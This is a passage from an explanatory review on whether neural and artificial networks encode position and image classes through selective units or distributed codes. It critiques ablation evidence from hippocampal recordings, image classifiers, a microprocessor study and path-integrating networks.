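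Another reviewer compared the units with real cells in more detail and found the resemblance weak. The activity of the network's head-direction units also varied a good deal with position, whereas the activity of most head-direction cells in the brain hardly does. When an experimenter moves a prominent landmark, the preferred directions of the brain's head-direction cells rotate together, even in cells that fire when the animal faces away from the landmark. Units that each responded separately to the visible scene wouldn't rotate together in this way. The network's border units seemed to respond to a wall seen from a particular angle, while many border cells respond whichever way the animal faces. Place units without heading tuning were a small minority in the network, and the examples were more weakly tuned than cells in the brain.

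The reviewer also objected that decoding position from many weakly tuned units is unsurprising and does not measure spatial cognition. To support their claim, Luo and colleagues would have needed to remove the tuned units from a network that navigates and measure how well it still navigated. Other researchers have run such experiments on path-integrating networks.

The remaining reviewer pointed out that the analysis did not cover grid cells. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* includes a small image-classifying network with four layers of 256 units, but its inputs were handwritten digits or features of photographs, so it can't show whether grid units would appear in a network that views a room from many positions.

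That reviewer also argued that training with a spatial error signal had turned the networks into navigation systems. This seems to be a misunderstanding, because only the decoders learned from spatial errors, and position could be decoded even from networks with random weights.

In their reply, Luo and colleagues described their networks as a null model, not a proposed model of the brain. The networks provide a baseline for what one would expect to find in a system with no spatial function. Before researchers credit a newly discovered cell type with a special role, they should check that such a system couldn't have produced the same evidence.

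This is a good reply to the complaint that the networks don't reproduce everything known about spatial cells. A null model doesn't have to. If untrained networks contain units that pass the tests for place cells, passing those tests is weak evidence of a role in navigation. But the reply doesn't justify the paper's stronger conclusions, such as its recommendation that the search for cell types "be relegated to history". As one reviewer put it, showing that a null model exists isn't enough. The researchers would also have to show that cells in the brain are no better tuned, no more reliable and no more useful than the units in the null model, and they didn't compare the two. Neuroscientists also have evidence from experiments that manipulate place cells directly, which a null model for tuning doesn't address.

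Luo and colleagues planned to blur the images to match rodent vision, vary the room and test how the units respond when the environment changes. eLife lists the published version, dated 28 August 2024, as not revised, so it includes none of these experiments.

### Decoding position from the mouse hippocampus

Some evidence for a distributed code comes from recordings of mouse brains. In *A Distributed Neural Code in the Dentate Gyrus and in CA1*, Stefanini, Kushnir and colleagues (2020) recorded from two parts of the hippocampus in mice moving freely around an enclosure. They used head-mounted miniature microscopes to detect changes in calcium, which indicate that a cell is active. They recorded 1,109 cells from the dentate gyrus in three mice and 863 from CA1 in another three.

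The researchers counted a cell as a place cell if its spatial information was more than three standard deviations above the average for shuffled versions of its own activity. By this test, 352 cells in the dentate gyrus (32%) were place cells, but only 38 in CA1 (4%). Earlier studies had found far more in CA1. They attribute the difference to newer image-processing software, which also detects cells that are rarely active. Leaving those cells out raises the percentage considerably.

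To decode position, they divided each enclosure into 64 regions and trained a linear classifier for each of the 2,016 pairs of regions. Each classifier voted for one of its two regions, and the region with the most votes was the decoded position. In both parts of the hippocampus, the median error was about the size of the mouse.

They then calculated how important each cell was to the decoder. If wᵢₖ is the weight that classifier k gives to cell i, the cell's importance index is

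ωᵢ = Σₖ ( |wᵢₖ| / Σⱼ |wⱼₖ| )

In each classifier, a cell's share of importance is proportional to the size of its weight, and the shares sum to 1. For example, if a classifier's weights are 2, −1 and 1, the three cells' shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A cell's index is the sum of its shares across all the classifiers.

To check the index, the researchers decoded position from groups of 50 cells. Decoding worked significantly better with the 50 most important cells than with the 50 least important, but even the least important gave results better than chance. The researchers also measured inequality with the Gini coefficient and found that importance was spread fairly evenly across the cells. Stefanini described the code as "highly distributed, almost egalitarian" in an interview with Columbia's Zuckerman Institute.

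The even spread of importance is weaker evidence for a distributed code than it appears, because a perfectly selective code could also produce it. If there were 64 cells, each active in only one of the 64 regions, the classifier for any two regions would split its weight equally between their two cells and give the other 62 none. Each cell would contribute to 63 classifiers and have an index of 31.5, so importance would be perfectly equal. A low Gini coefficient therefore shows that no small group of cells encodes position as a whole, but it doesn't show that each position depends on many cells.

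Stefanini and colleagues found that cells with more significant spatial information tended to be more important, but there were many exceptions. Some of the most important cells were not place cells, and some place cells had little importance. A cell's overall activity correlated strongly with its importance, and they found no other obvious property that predicted it.

The usual spatial information score, without the correction for shuffled activity, was negatively correlated with importance. A cell that is active only a few times, by chance always during the same visit to one spot, gets a high score but is useless for decoding other visits. An experimenter who removed the cells with the highest uncorrected scores would therefore tend to remove unreliable cells first. Decoding might get only slightly worse, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that spatial tuning doesn't matter.

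Position was also decodable from the non-place cells alone, with errors well below chance. This is a weak test in CA1, where 825 of the 863 cells were non-place cells, so excluding the place cells removed very little. It is a better test in the dentate gyrus, where excluding the place cells removed almost a third of the population. However, Stefanini and colleagues point out that some non-place cells may contain spatial information but fail the test for place cells because their activity is noisy or the recording is short. The result is therefore good evidence that many weakly tuned cells can jointly encode position, but not that tuning is irrelevant.

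Cells without any tuning of their own can still contribute through their correlations with other cells, as unit C did in the corridor. To test for this, the researchers replaced each cell's activity on one visit to a region with its activity on another visit to the same region. They shuffled each cell separately, so the cells kept their spatial tuning but no longer varied together from visit to visit. In the corridor, this would pair A's activity from one visit with C's from another, so the heading signals would no longer cancel.

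Decoding got worse without the correlations in four of the six mice. Performance fell consistently in CA1, by about 20%, but hardly changed in the dentate gyrus. The CA1 result is probably the study's clearest evidence for a code that single-cell tuning can't capture, though the decoder kept most of its accuracy without the correlations. In the dentate gyrus, the decoder seems to have relied mostly on what each cell contributed by itself.

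### Why a brain might mix variables

Stefanini and colleagues found little sign that separate groups of cells encoded position and direction of movement. Cells that were important for one tended to be important for the other, even after the researchers accounted for overall activity. Murano, Nakajima and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple types of navigational information are independently encoded in the population activities*, describe a somewhat more divided arrangement in the dentate gyrus, where position, speed and direction of movement were encoded independently, but in partly overlapping populations rather than strictly separate ones.

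Mixing variables makes cells look poorly tuned, but it can make their signals more useful. Stefanini and colleagues give the example of a downstream neuron that must respond when the animal faces the centre of an enclosure from either of two opposite corners, but not when it faces outwards. The neuron should respond in the south-west corner when the animal faces north-east, and in the north-east corner when it faces south-west.

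If some cells encode only position and others only heading, a later neuron that adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold can't respond only when the agent is in the south-west corner facing north-east or in the north-east corner facing south-west. Let a and b be the inputs from the position cells in the south-west and north-east corners, and let c and d be the inputs from the heading cells when the agent faces north-east and south-west. The neuron must respond to a + c and b + d, so both sums must be above the threshold. It must not respond to a + d or b + c, so neither of those sums can be above it. These requirements contradict each other, because each pair of sums adds up to a + b + c + d, which would have to be more than twice the threshold for the first pair and no more than twice the threshold for the second.

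Cells that respond to particular combinations of position and heading solve the problem, because the later neuron can weight each combination separately. This partly answers Dorrell and Whittington's point that distributed codes need further nonlinear processing before later stages can use them, because cells with the right kind of mixed selectivity have already done some of that processing.

The argument favours mixed selectivity, but not necessarily a distributed code. A brain could dedicate one cell to each combination of place and heading, which would be a selective code for combinations. This code would need 512 cells for the 64 regions and 8 directions that Stefanini and colleagues used, and each additional variable would multiply that number. A distributed code can represent the same combinations with fewer cells.

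## The case that ablation cannot tell the two codes apart

Sceptics about ablation think we cannot infer a selective code from large damage or a distributed code from small damage. In their view, the size of the harm depends on redundancy (how many other units carry the same information) and on reliance (how much the later stages of the network use the removed units). Both kinds of code can vary in redundancy and reliance. A distributed code can even be the easier one to break, because a code that represents more with fewer units has fewer units to spare.

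### Sixteen positions and two codes

Suppose an agent moves along a corridor with 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15, and spends equal time at each. Code A has 16 place units, each active only at its own position. Code B has 4 units, standing for 8, 4, 2 and 1, that encode the position in binary. At position 11, for example, the units for 8, 2 and 1 are active.

Code A is as selective as a code can be, and code B is distributed. The decoder for code A outputs the position whose unit is active, and the decoder for code B adds up the values of the active units. Without noise, both decoders always give the correct position.

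If we silence the place unit for position 11, no unit is active when the agent is there, and the decoder has to guess. It is still right at the other 15 positions, so its accuracy is 15/16, or about 94%. If we instead silence the binary unit for 8, the decoder outputs 3 when the agent is at 11, and it is off by 8 at every position from 8 to 15, so its accuracy is 50%. Silencing any other binary unit also lowers accuracy to 50%, since each one is active at exactly eight positions.

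Refitting the decoder widens the gap. In code A, all units are now silent only at position 11, so a decoder retrained on all 16 positions learns to decode silence as 11 and returns to 100% accuracy. In code B, the 16 positions now form eight pairs with identical activity, such as positions 3 and 11. Even the best possible decoder can get only one position in each pair right, so accuracy stays at 50%.

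The distributed code, B, is still more fragile when the same fraction of each code is silenced. One unit is a quarter of code B but only a sixteenth of code A, so the matching ablation in code A silences four place units. The original decoder is then right at 12 of the 16 positions (75%). A refitted decoder is right at 13 (81%), because it can map silence to one of the four positions whose units were silenced.

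Tuning scores don't predict the damage either. By the usual spatial information measure, each place unit scores 4 bits and each binary unit scores 1 bit, yet removing a binary unit lowers accuracy eight times as much. Untuned units can matter too, as unit C did in the earlier corridor. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) gives a more extreme case, in which the answer depends on whether two units differ, though neither is tuned.

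### How copies hide the damage

Code B is fragile because it has no spare units, not because it is distributed. Suppose we replace every unit in both codes with ten identical copies, so code A has 160 units and code B has 40. The decoder counts a signal as present if any of its copies is active. We then silence exactly half of all the units at random.

A place unit's signal disappears only if all ten copies are in the silenced half. The first copy has an 80/160 chance of being there. If it is, the second has a 79/159 chance, and so on down to 71/151 for the tenth. Multiplying these fractions gives about 0.0007. For a binary unit, the fractions run from 20/40 to 11/31, and their product is about 0.0002. If each unit were instead silenced independently with probability ½, the chance would be 1 in 1,024 for both codes. A given signal therefore disappears less than once in a thousand attempts.

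| Test | Accuracy of code A (place units) | Accuracy of code B (binary units) |
|---|---|---|
| Silence one unit, original decoder | 94% | 50% |
| Silence one unit, refitted decoder | 100% | 50% |
| Silence a quarter of the units, original decoder | 75% | 50% |
| Ten copies of each unit, silence a random half | Above 99.9% | Above 99.9% |

An experimenter who ran only the last test would conclude that both codes were distributed, while one who ran only the first would probably call code B selective.

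The outcome also depends on how later stages read the copies. If the decoder needed at least six active copies to detect a signal, silencing half the units would make it miss each signal more than 60% of the time in either code, even though the activity of the surviving units would not change.

A network's reliance on each code can vary just as freely. If a network contained both codes but its output stage were connected only to the binary units, silencing all 16 place units would not change its output. If the output stage were connected only to the place units, silencing them would stop the network from working, even though their activity maps would be the same in both cases.

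Training can easily produce copies of a signal. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, point out that copying information to several units can make a network robust to the dropout used in training, but that training gives no incentive for more copies than this requires. They trained networks with 10%, 20% or 30% of units dropped at random. The networks lost little accuracy until the share of units ablated exceeded the share dropped in training. Beyond that, networks that had memorised randomly assigned labels got worse much faster than networks trained on the true labels. Banino and colleagues trained their grid-like layer with half its units dropped at every step, so it may well have had spare copies of its spatial signals.

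### Where the damage falls

The two codes do differ in where damage causes errors. If every unit has ten copies, silencing all ten copies of the place unit for position 11 causes errors only at position 11. Silencing all ten copies of a binary unit causes errors at eight positions. These positions fill one half of the corridor for the unit that stands for 8, and are every other position for the unit that stands for 1.

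To run this test, the experimenter has to find every copy of a unit, since one surviving copy hides the damage completely. The obvious way to find the copies is to compare activity maps, which already show how many positions each unit responds to. The experimenter would therefore know most of what distinguishes the codes before removing anything, and the ablation would add only that the network relies on these units.

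The test isn't entirely circular, because an experimenter could find the copies by checking which units' activity is correlated, without knowing the agent's position. This would work perfectly in the corridor. In a real network, units tend to have partly overlapping fields, so the experimenter has to decide how similar two units must be to count as copies.

The experimenter also has to choose the right variable and measure it finely enough. If the experimenter measured only which half of the corridor the agent was in, removing every copy of the unit for 1 would seem harmless. The errors must come from the network's own output or from the original decoder, because refitting the decoder would repair code A and erase the error profile that identifies it.

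### Selective units in image classifiers

Researchers studying image classifiers had a similar dispute, with classes of images in place of positions. Morcos and colleagues measured each unit's class selectivity from μ_max, its mean activity for its favourite class, and μ_rest, its mean activity for all the other classes:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

This has the same form as the border score. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1, and a unit equally active for every class scores 0.

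Morcos and colleagues then silenced units one at a time and measured the rise in the network's overall error. In a small network that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from silencing it was 0.095, close to zero. In a convolutional network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. The early layers produced most of this negative correlation, and the later layers showed no relationship. They concluded that selective units might be unnecessary or even harmful, and that studying them could mislead researchers about how a network works.

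Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but also measured the harm to each class. In one network, which sorted photographs into 365 types of scene, silencing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%. But accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Silencing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. In the last convolutional layer, silencing any one of more than half the units lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

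Both results can be true because a loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by only 0.06 points. Zhou and colleagues found that ablating more selective units did less harm to overall accuracy but more harm to the class that suffered most. They could predict which class that would be from the unit's selectivity for each class. In networks that they hadn't used to fit the predictor, it was right 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes.

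The worst of 365 results will look bad partly by chance, so it needs a baseline. They randomly rotated the layer's activity, which replaces the units with the same number of arbitrary mixtures of units, and then removed one mixture at a time. This harmed the worst-hit class less than removing single units did. Class information in these networks was therefore concentrated to some extent in individual units, which is evidence of selectivity.

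Their test of removing several units is weaker evidence about the code. Removing the ten units most important to a class lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 points, while removing random units made almost no difference. But the test is partly circular because they had chosen the ten units for the harm their removal did, and Luo and colleagues' ranking by coefficients has a similar problem.

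Even a detailed damage profile can be ambiguous if the experimenter removes only one unit at a time. Zhou and colleagues trained a network with half of one layer's units dropped at random, and found that removing any single unit from that layer then did less harm to the worst-hit class than it did without dropout. They took this to mean that class information had spread across the units, but copies of selective units would have produced the same flat profile. The units' activity was better evidence of spreading, since dropout also greatly reduced the number of units that responded to a recognisable concept.

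### What later work found

Amjad and colleagues offered another explanation for the lack of a link between selectivity and importance. In their networks, units in later layers were generally more selective, but removing them did less harm, partly because they were more redundant. Suppose silencing two early units with selectivities of 0.1 and 0.3 lowers performance by 4 and 6 points, while silencing two later units with selectivities of 0.6 and 0.8 lowers it by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer the more selective unit matters more, but across all four units the more selective ones seem to matter less, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

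When Amjad and colleagues removed growing numbers of units from one layer at a time, removing the most selective units generally did more harm than removing random ones. Morcos and colleagues had also looked at layers separately, so analysing one layer at a time doesn't fully reconcile the two sets of results. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity during training, may account for some of the remaining difference. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship between selectivity and harm in networks trained with it.

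Redundancy complicates the idea of importance. In one layer of 500 units, the network lost its ability to classify images only after about 250 units were removed, starting with the most informative. Yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance, so the network did not need the other 150 even though they carried information.

Two years later, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argued that ablation was the wrong tool for the question. Silencing one unit shows what happens to a network that was counting on that unit, and copies may hide even that. It can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. They therefore changed the training objective:

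loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. In one network, the penalty cut mean selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. In another, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by over 2%. Rewarding selectivity made every network worse. The researchers also checked that selectivity hadn't simply moved from single units into weighted combinations of units.

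This is strong evidence that networks can classify images without very selective units. It doesn't show whether ordinary networks use the selective units they have, or whether such units help them learn. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity matters in the first few passes through the training data. An experimenter could test spatial tuning the same way, by penalising place or border scores during training and seeing whether the network still learned to navigate.

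Recent experiments on other kinds of network have also found groups of units that matter more than others. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that silencing class-specific units in an audio model affected particular classes more clearly than silencing random units, which did smaller and more scattered damage. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) describes silencing 2,672 of a language model's 36,864 units, chosen because they had close counterparts in another model. This made the model much worse at predicting text than silencing the same number of other units from the same layers did. Matching the layers deals with the problem that Amjad and colleagues identified, but the result shows only that the model relied on these units, which could belong to either kind of code.

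A single unit can look unimportant even when the model uses the information it carries. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), silencing the output of a unit that distinguished grammatical words from content words barely changed a language model's predictions. The paper attributes this to redundancy and recommends simultaneously removing a feature from all the units that carry it.

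### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

Damage profiles have another weakness, which is easiest to see in a machine whose workings are already known. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the chip that ran early Atari games. They removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

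Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of the games. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that the transistors needed only for *Donkey Kong* were specific to that game. Jonas and Kording call such a finding "grossly misleading", because no transistor is specific to a game. Each one helps to perform a simple operation, such as addition, that one game may need at start-up when the others don't.

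Their tuning results were misleading in a similar way. Some transistors switched on at rates that varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but the ones they examined had no direct role in setting that brightness.

This makes it hard to identify a selective code by its damage profile. If silencing a unit makes an agent lose its way only in the north-east corner, the unit might represent that corner, or it might detect vertical edges everywhere and matter only there because the agent has no other landmark. Zhou and colleagues' bed unit is a milder case. Silencing it affected the classification of bedrooms and youth hostels, but the unit responded to beds, which they knew because they had also looked at the images that activated it.

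The chip isn't a perfect stand-in for a brain or a trained network. It has little of their redundancy, and removing a part tends to stop a game altogether instead of making it slightly worse. But the objection requires only that different tasks make different demands on general-purpose parts, which is surely true of navigation as well.

### Better-designed removals

Jonas and Kording suggest that the results of removing parts would have meant more if they had isolated a single function, for example by making the chip repeat one arithmetic operation. Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, attribute more of the problem to the choice of behaviour. The chip ran for ten seconds with nobody playing, and the experiment tested no hypothesis about what the chip had to do. An engineer would first work out what the game required, such as tracking positions on the screen,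 keeping score and responding to the joystick, and then look for the parts responsible.

In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster suggests controlling the inputs to small circuits and observing their outputs. A researcher could start with one transistor, then move on to the handful that make up a logic gate, and then to an adder. This might well recover a chip's organisation, but Benster notes that nobody knows whether the brain divides into modules in the same way.

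In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) answered the microprocessor study with an experiment. They evolved a 19-unit network to play *Space Invaders*. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. Removing the unit that selected "no action" had almost no effect, but cutting only that unit's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection.

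One input pushed the unit towards "no action", while the unit's connection to itself limited its activity. Without that connection, the unit became too active and the agent spent much of its time doing nothing. Removing the whole unit prevented this, so the agent played as usual. When Fakhar and Hilgetag removed units in many combinations, they found that this unit was the most influential, even though the network could do without it. The harm from one removal therefore depends on which other parts are still working.

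Fakhar and Hilgetag recommend using single removals alongside other methods to test hypotheses, and relying on them less to map functions onto parts. In the corridor, an experimenter who suspected a place code could predict that removing one full set of copies would cause errors at only one position. If errors appeared at eight positions, that would be strong evidence against a place code. Errors at only one would support the hypothesis, but they could also occur if the removed units detected some feature visible only from that position.

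## Does removing tuned units harm path integration more than removing others?

Three studies removed particular types of unit from networks trained to path integrate. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because the studies removed different numbers of units from different parts of the network. Nayebi and colleagues found that grid and border units mattered about as much as heterogeneous units. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, found that band-like units were crucial and that grid units mattered no more than random ones. Redman, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Not so griddy*, found that grid, border and band units all mattered more than random ones, but mainly in networks that tracked a single agent.

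The networks were otherwise very similar. Each study removed units from a layer of 4,096 whose activity couldn't go below zero. Each network had to reproduce the activity of 512 simulated place cells, using the targets with a ring of suppressed activity that Schaeffer's group criticised. The number of grid units in all three studies may therefore depend heavily on the choice of target. The paths were only 20 steps of 20 milliseconds each, or 0.4 seconds in total, compared with 15 seconds in the experiment by Banino and colleagues.

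The researchers estimated position by averaging the field centres of the three most active outputs. This measure is coarse. With 512 centres in an arena 2.2 metres wide, there is one centre for each patch about 10 cm across, and a disturbance that leaves the same three outputs most active doesn't change the estimate. Small amounts of harm can therefore easily go unnoticed, whichever units are removed.

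### Silencing units after the path integration is done

Nayebi and colleagues tested two recurrent networks, a UGRNN and an LSTM. Both have learned gates that control how much previous activity each unit keeps at each step. Of the many networks the researchers trained, these two were among the best at predicting the activity of mouse entorhinal cells.

The researchers silenced every unit with a grid score above 0.3, which was 21% to 24% of the layer, or roughly 860 to 980 units. In a separate test, they silenced every unit with a border score above 0.5, which was 16% to 20% of the layer. For comparison, they silenced the same number of units drawn at random from below the threshold, and repeated the draw 100 times.

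The networks lost at most 1% to 4% of their performance. Dropout can't explain this robustness, because Nayebi and colleagues didn't use it in this layer. They then raised the thresholds so that only the most grid-like or border-like units counted as tuned. At these strict thresholds, silencing tuned units did about as much harm as silencing heterogeneous ones. At the loosest grid threshold, the UGRNN lost slightly more from silencing grid units, while the LSTM lost slightly more from silencing heterogeneous units.

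The agreement at strict thresholds is weak evidence, because raising the threshold also means removing fewer units. The network in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* had 542 units with grid scores above 0.1 but only 58 with scores above 0.3. If removing 900 units lowers a network's performance by at most 4%, removing a few dozen will barely change it, whatever those units do.

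The disagreement at the loose threshold could come from the different gates or from chance. The 100 random draws show how much the result depends on the choice of control units, but not how much it would change if the researchers retrained the network. Retraining can make a large difference. Across ten training runs, the network in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* developed 30 grid-like units on average, with a standard deviation of 19.

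A bigger problem is that the experiment couldn't have shown which units do the path integration. In both networks, velocity entered a recurrent layer, which passed its activity to a second layer, which drove the place-cell outputs. The silenced units were all in the second layer, which sends nothing back, so the recurrent layer tracked position exactly as before. The experiment tested how the network turns a position estimate into place-cell activity, so it doesn't support the conclusion that grid and border units are no more essential to path integration than heterogeneous ones.

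The control group may also be a problem, because Nayebi and colleagues sorted units only by grid score and border score. A band unit, even one with perfect stripes, would usually fail both tests and count as heterogeneous. If band units are important for path integration, comparing "grid" with "heterogeneous" units puts some of the most important units in the control group.

### Stripes that form a torus

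Schøyen and colleagues used a simpler network, with no gates or second layer. Its 4,096 recurrent units drove the outputs directly, so removing them could disrupt the integration itself. The network learned three square environments of the same size. The researchers scattered the place-cell targets differently in each one, imitating how place cells change their fields when an animal moves to a different room.

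The researchers sorted the units by the symmetry of their activity maps. They rotated each map through a full turn in small steps, correlated every rotated map with the original, and grouped units whose correlations rose and fell in the same way. This separates band-like units from grid units because stripes line up with themselves only after half a turn. After excluding 954 silent units and 11 unusually active ones, the researchers found 18 clusters. Three of these contained band-like units, with stripes in three directions about 60 degrees apart. Together, these three clusters had 604 units, whose joint activity formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

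Stripes in different directions produce a torus because the activity of each set of band units repeats at regular distances. Suppose one set has north–south stripes 80 cm apart. Its activity returns to its starting pattern each time the agent walks 80 cm east, and doesn't change when the agent walks north. It therefore gives the agent's position within an 80 cm cycle. A second set, with stripes in another direction, gives the position within a second cycle. Each pair of positions corresponds to one point on a torus, where the first is the position around the doughnut and the second is the position around its tube. The third set adds no new dimension, because when all three sets have the same spacing and their directions differ by 60 degrees, the first two positions determine the third.

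In this picture, path integration means turning each clock by the right amount at every step. A 10 cm step east turns the first clock by an eighth of a cycle.

The torus persisted in all three environments. Between environments, the band-like units' patterns mostly shifted together or stayed in place, and their orientation changed by less than 2 degrees on average. The 604 units with the highest grid scores did not form a similarly simple shape. This is surprising because recordings from real grid cells do show a torus, so in this respect the band-like units resembled real grid cells more closely than these units did.

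Only 56 units belonged to both groups. Two random groups of 604 would share about 89 units, or about 116 if both came only from the active units. Choosing units by grid score therefore picked fewer of the units in the torus than choosing at random would.

Schøyen and colleagues then silenced up to 360 units, in increments of 10, by setting their incoming weights to zero. They measured the position error at the last step of the path and repeated each experiment 30 times.

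| Units removed | Effect on the torus | Effect on path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Random units | Intact even after 200 | Error rose slowly |
| Units with the highest grid scores | Not reported | About the same as random removal |
| 50 band-like units | Still there, but one of its holes was less distinct | Error rose faster than with random removal |
| 200 band-like units | Gone | Almost complete failure |

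Two hundred units are only 5% of the layer. Nayebi and colleagues removed more than four times as many and barely affected their networks, but the units they removed weren't part of the recurrent loop.

Random removal was a weaker control than it appears, because 23% of the 4,096 units sampled were silent. Removing 200 units at random therefore took out only about 153 active ones. This doesn't explain the difference between band-like and grid units, since the top grid units were presumably all active and removing them still did no more harm than random removal. But the band-like units may have been more active than the grid units, and Schøyen and colleagues don't report matching the two for activity. The pruning results also seem to come from one trained network, with only the removed units and test paths varying between repetitions.

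When the researchers removed 100 grid units, the error stayed almost flat along the path. This suggests that the grid units mainly helped convert the position into place-cell outputs. Damage to the integration should cause an error that grows as the agent moves. A network that loses 1 cm at each step is 1 cm off after one step and 20 cm off after twenty, whereas a fault in the conversion might cause an error of 5 cm throughout. Longer paths would therefore probably widen the gap between the effects of removing band-like units and removing grid units, since only integration errors keep growing.

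Removing two clusters of border-like units also raised the error significantly. Schøyen and colleagues didn't pursue this because the clusters were small, but it suggests that border-like units were important despite being few. They might correct errors at the walls or keep the recurrent activity stable.

### Five networks that tracked one agent

Redman and colleagues trained five networks of the same basic design to track one agent. They ranked the units by grid, border or band score and removed the top 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25%. Because there was no standard band score, they compared each unit's activity map with wavy stripes of many frequencies and used the highest correlation. For the random control, they drew ten random sets of units from each network.

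Each combination of unit type and share removed had 5 errors from targeted removal and 50 from random removal. A one-sided rank test measured how consistently the targeted errors were larger. Its smallest possible p-value is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ (1 in 3,478,761), which occurs only if all 5 targeted errors exceed all 50 random ones. The p-values for border and band units reached this minimum at every share, including 5%.

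The results for grid units were weaker. Removing the top 5% did not do significantly more harm than random removal (p = 0.11). Removing the top 10% or more did, with p-values between 0.013 and 0.0000034.

These p-values overstate the evidence somewhat, because the 50 random errors come from only five networks and aren't independent. They also measure how consistent the effect is, not how large. The complete separation for border and band units is still hard to dismiss.

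| | Nayebi and colleagues | Schøyen and colleagues | Redman and colleagues, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | UGRNN and LSTM, both gated | Ungated recurrent network | Five ungated recurrent networks |
| Layer affected | After the recurrent layer | Recurrent layer | Recurrent layer |
| Selection | Grid score above 0.3 or border score above 0.5 | Band-like clusters, or the 604 highest grid scores | Highest grid, border or band scores |
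| Largest removal | 24% of the layer | 360 units (9%) | 25% of the layer |
| Control | Units below the threshold | Random units | Random units |
| Measure | Loss relative to the intact network | Position error at step 20 | Position error |
| Grid units | Similar to the control, with the two networks disagreeing at the loose threshold | Similar to the control | Worse than the control from 10% upwards |
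| Border units | Similar to the control | Two small clusters mattered | Worse than the control |
| Band units | Not tested separately | Far worse than the control | Worse than the control |

The two studies that removed recurrent units mostly agree where the fractions they removed overlap. Schøyen and colleagues removed at most 9% of the layer and found that removing grid units had no special effect. Redman and colleagues also found no significant effect from removing grid units at 5%. Both studies found a clear effect from removing band units at about 5%.

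The modest grid effect at larger shares may be due to silent units in the random control. Redman and colleagues don't say how many of their units were silent. If it was 23%, as in the network that Schøyen and colleagues pruned, removing 1,024 random units would take out only about 785 active ones. Removing any 1,024 active units might then do more harm than the control, whatever their tuning. This explanation is less convincing for border and band units, which stood out even at 5%.

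The same unit could also rank highly on more than one score, because the units with the highest border and band scores had some grid structure as well. Removing units that scored high for bands but low for grids, and then the reverse, would have been a cleaner test.

It is also unclear exactly how Redman and colleagues removed units. The formula they give covers only connections within the recurrent layer. If they left the other connections intact, a removed unit still received velocity and still fed the outputs. It would then send a signal about the latest movement instead of its usual one, which might harm path integration more than sending no signal.

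### Networks that tracked two agents

Redman and colleagues also trained five networks to track two agents at once. The networks received both agents' speeds and directions, and their targets were the summed place-cell activity for the two positions. To recover the positions, the researchers took the six most active outputs and split their field centres into two clusters.

The two-agent networks had lower grid scores and higher border and band scores than the one-agent networks. Removing their tuned units also had much less effect relative to random removal, judging by the p-values.

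| Share removed | Grid units | Border units | Band units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.046 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.029 |
| 15% | 0.98 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| 20% | 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Redman and colleagues concluded that tracking two agents had led to a more distributed and robust code. But the test can detect only whether targeted removal does more harm, so p-values near 1 mean that it tended to do less. The top grid units in these networks seem to have mattered less than average. The border and band results are erratic, and the three p-values below 0.05 would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests.

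One possible reason is that the "grid units" in the two-agent networks were only weakly grid-like. Units counted as grid units if their scores ranked in the top 25%, however weak their tuning was. Many of the highest-scoring units had honeycomb-like maps, with activity outside the points of the lattice. This could explain the result for grid units, but not for border and band units, which looked closer to the ideal than their counterparts in the one-agent networks.

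The two-agent networks were also less accurate before the researchers removed any units. Just under half of their paths had an error below 10 cm, and the error combined both agents' positions. A higher starting error can hide the damage from removing units. If independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, an extra 5 cm error raises a starting error of 5 cm to about 7 cm (a 41% increase), but raises one of 12 cm to only 13 cm (8%). This could make the difference between targeted and random removal harder to detect, but it wouldn't make the grid units look less important than random ones.

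Regularisation is harder to rule out. Redman and colleagues say they weakened the penalty on large recurrent weights from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ for the two-agent networks, but their table of settings lists only 10⁻⁶ and doesn't separate the two tasks. If the one-agent networks had the stronger penalty, the two groups differed in both task and penalty. A strong penalty might well leave more units silent, and the network with 954 silent units had a penalty of 10⁻⁴. With fewer silent units, random removal takes out more active ones and does more harm, so the contrast with targeted removal shrinks even if the code stays the same.

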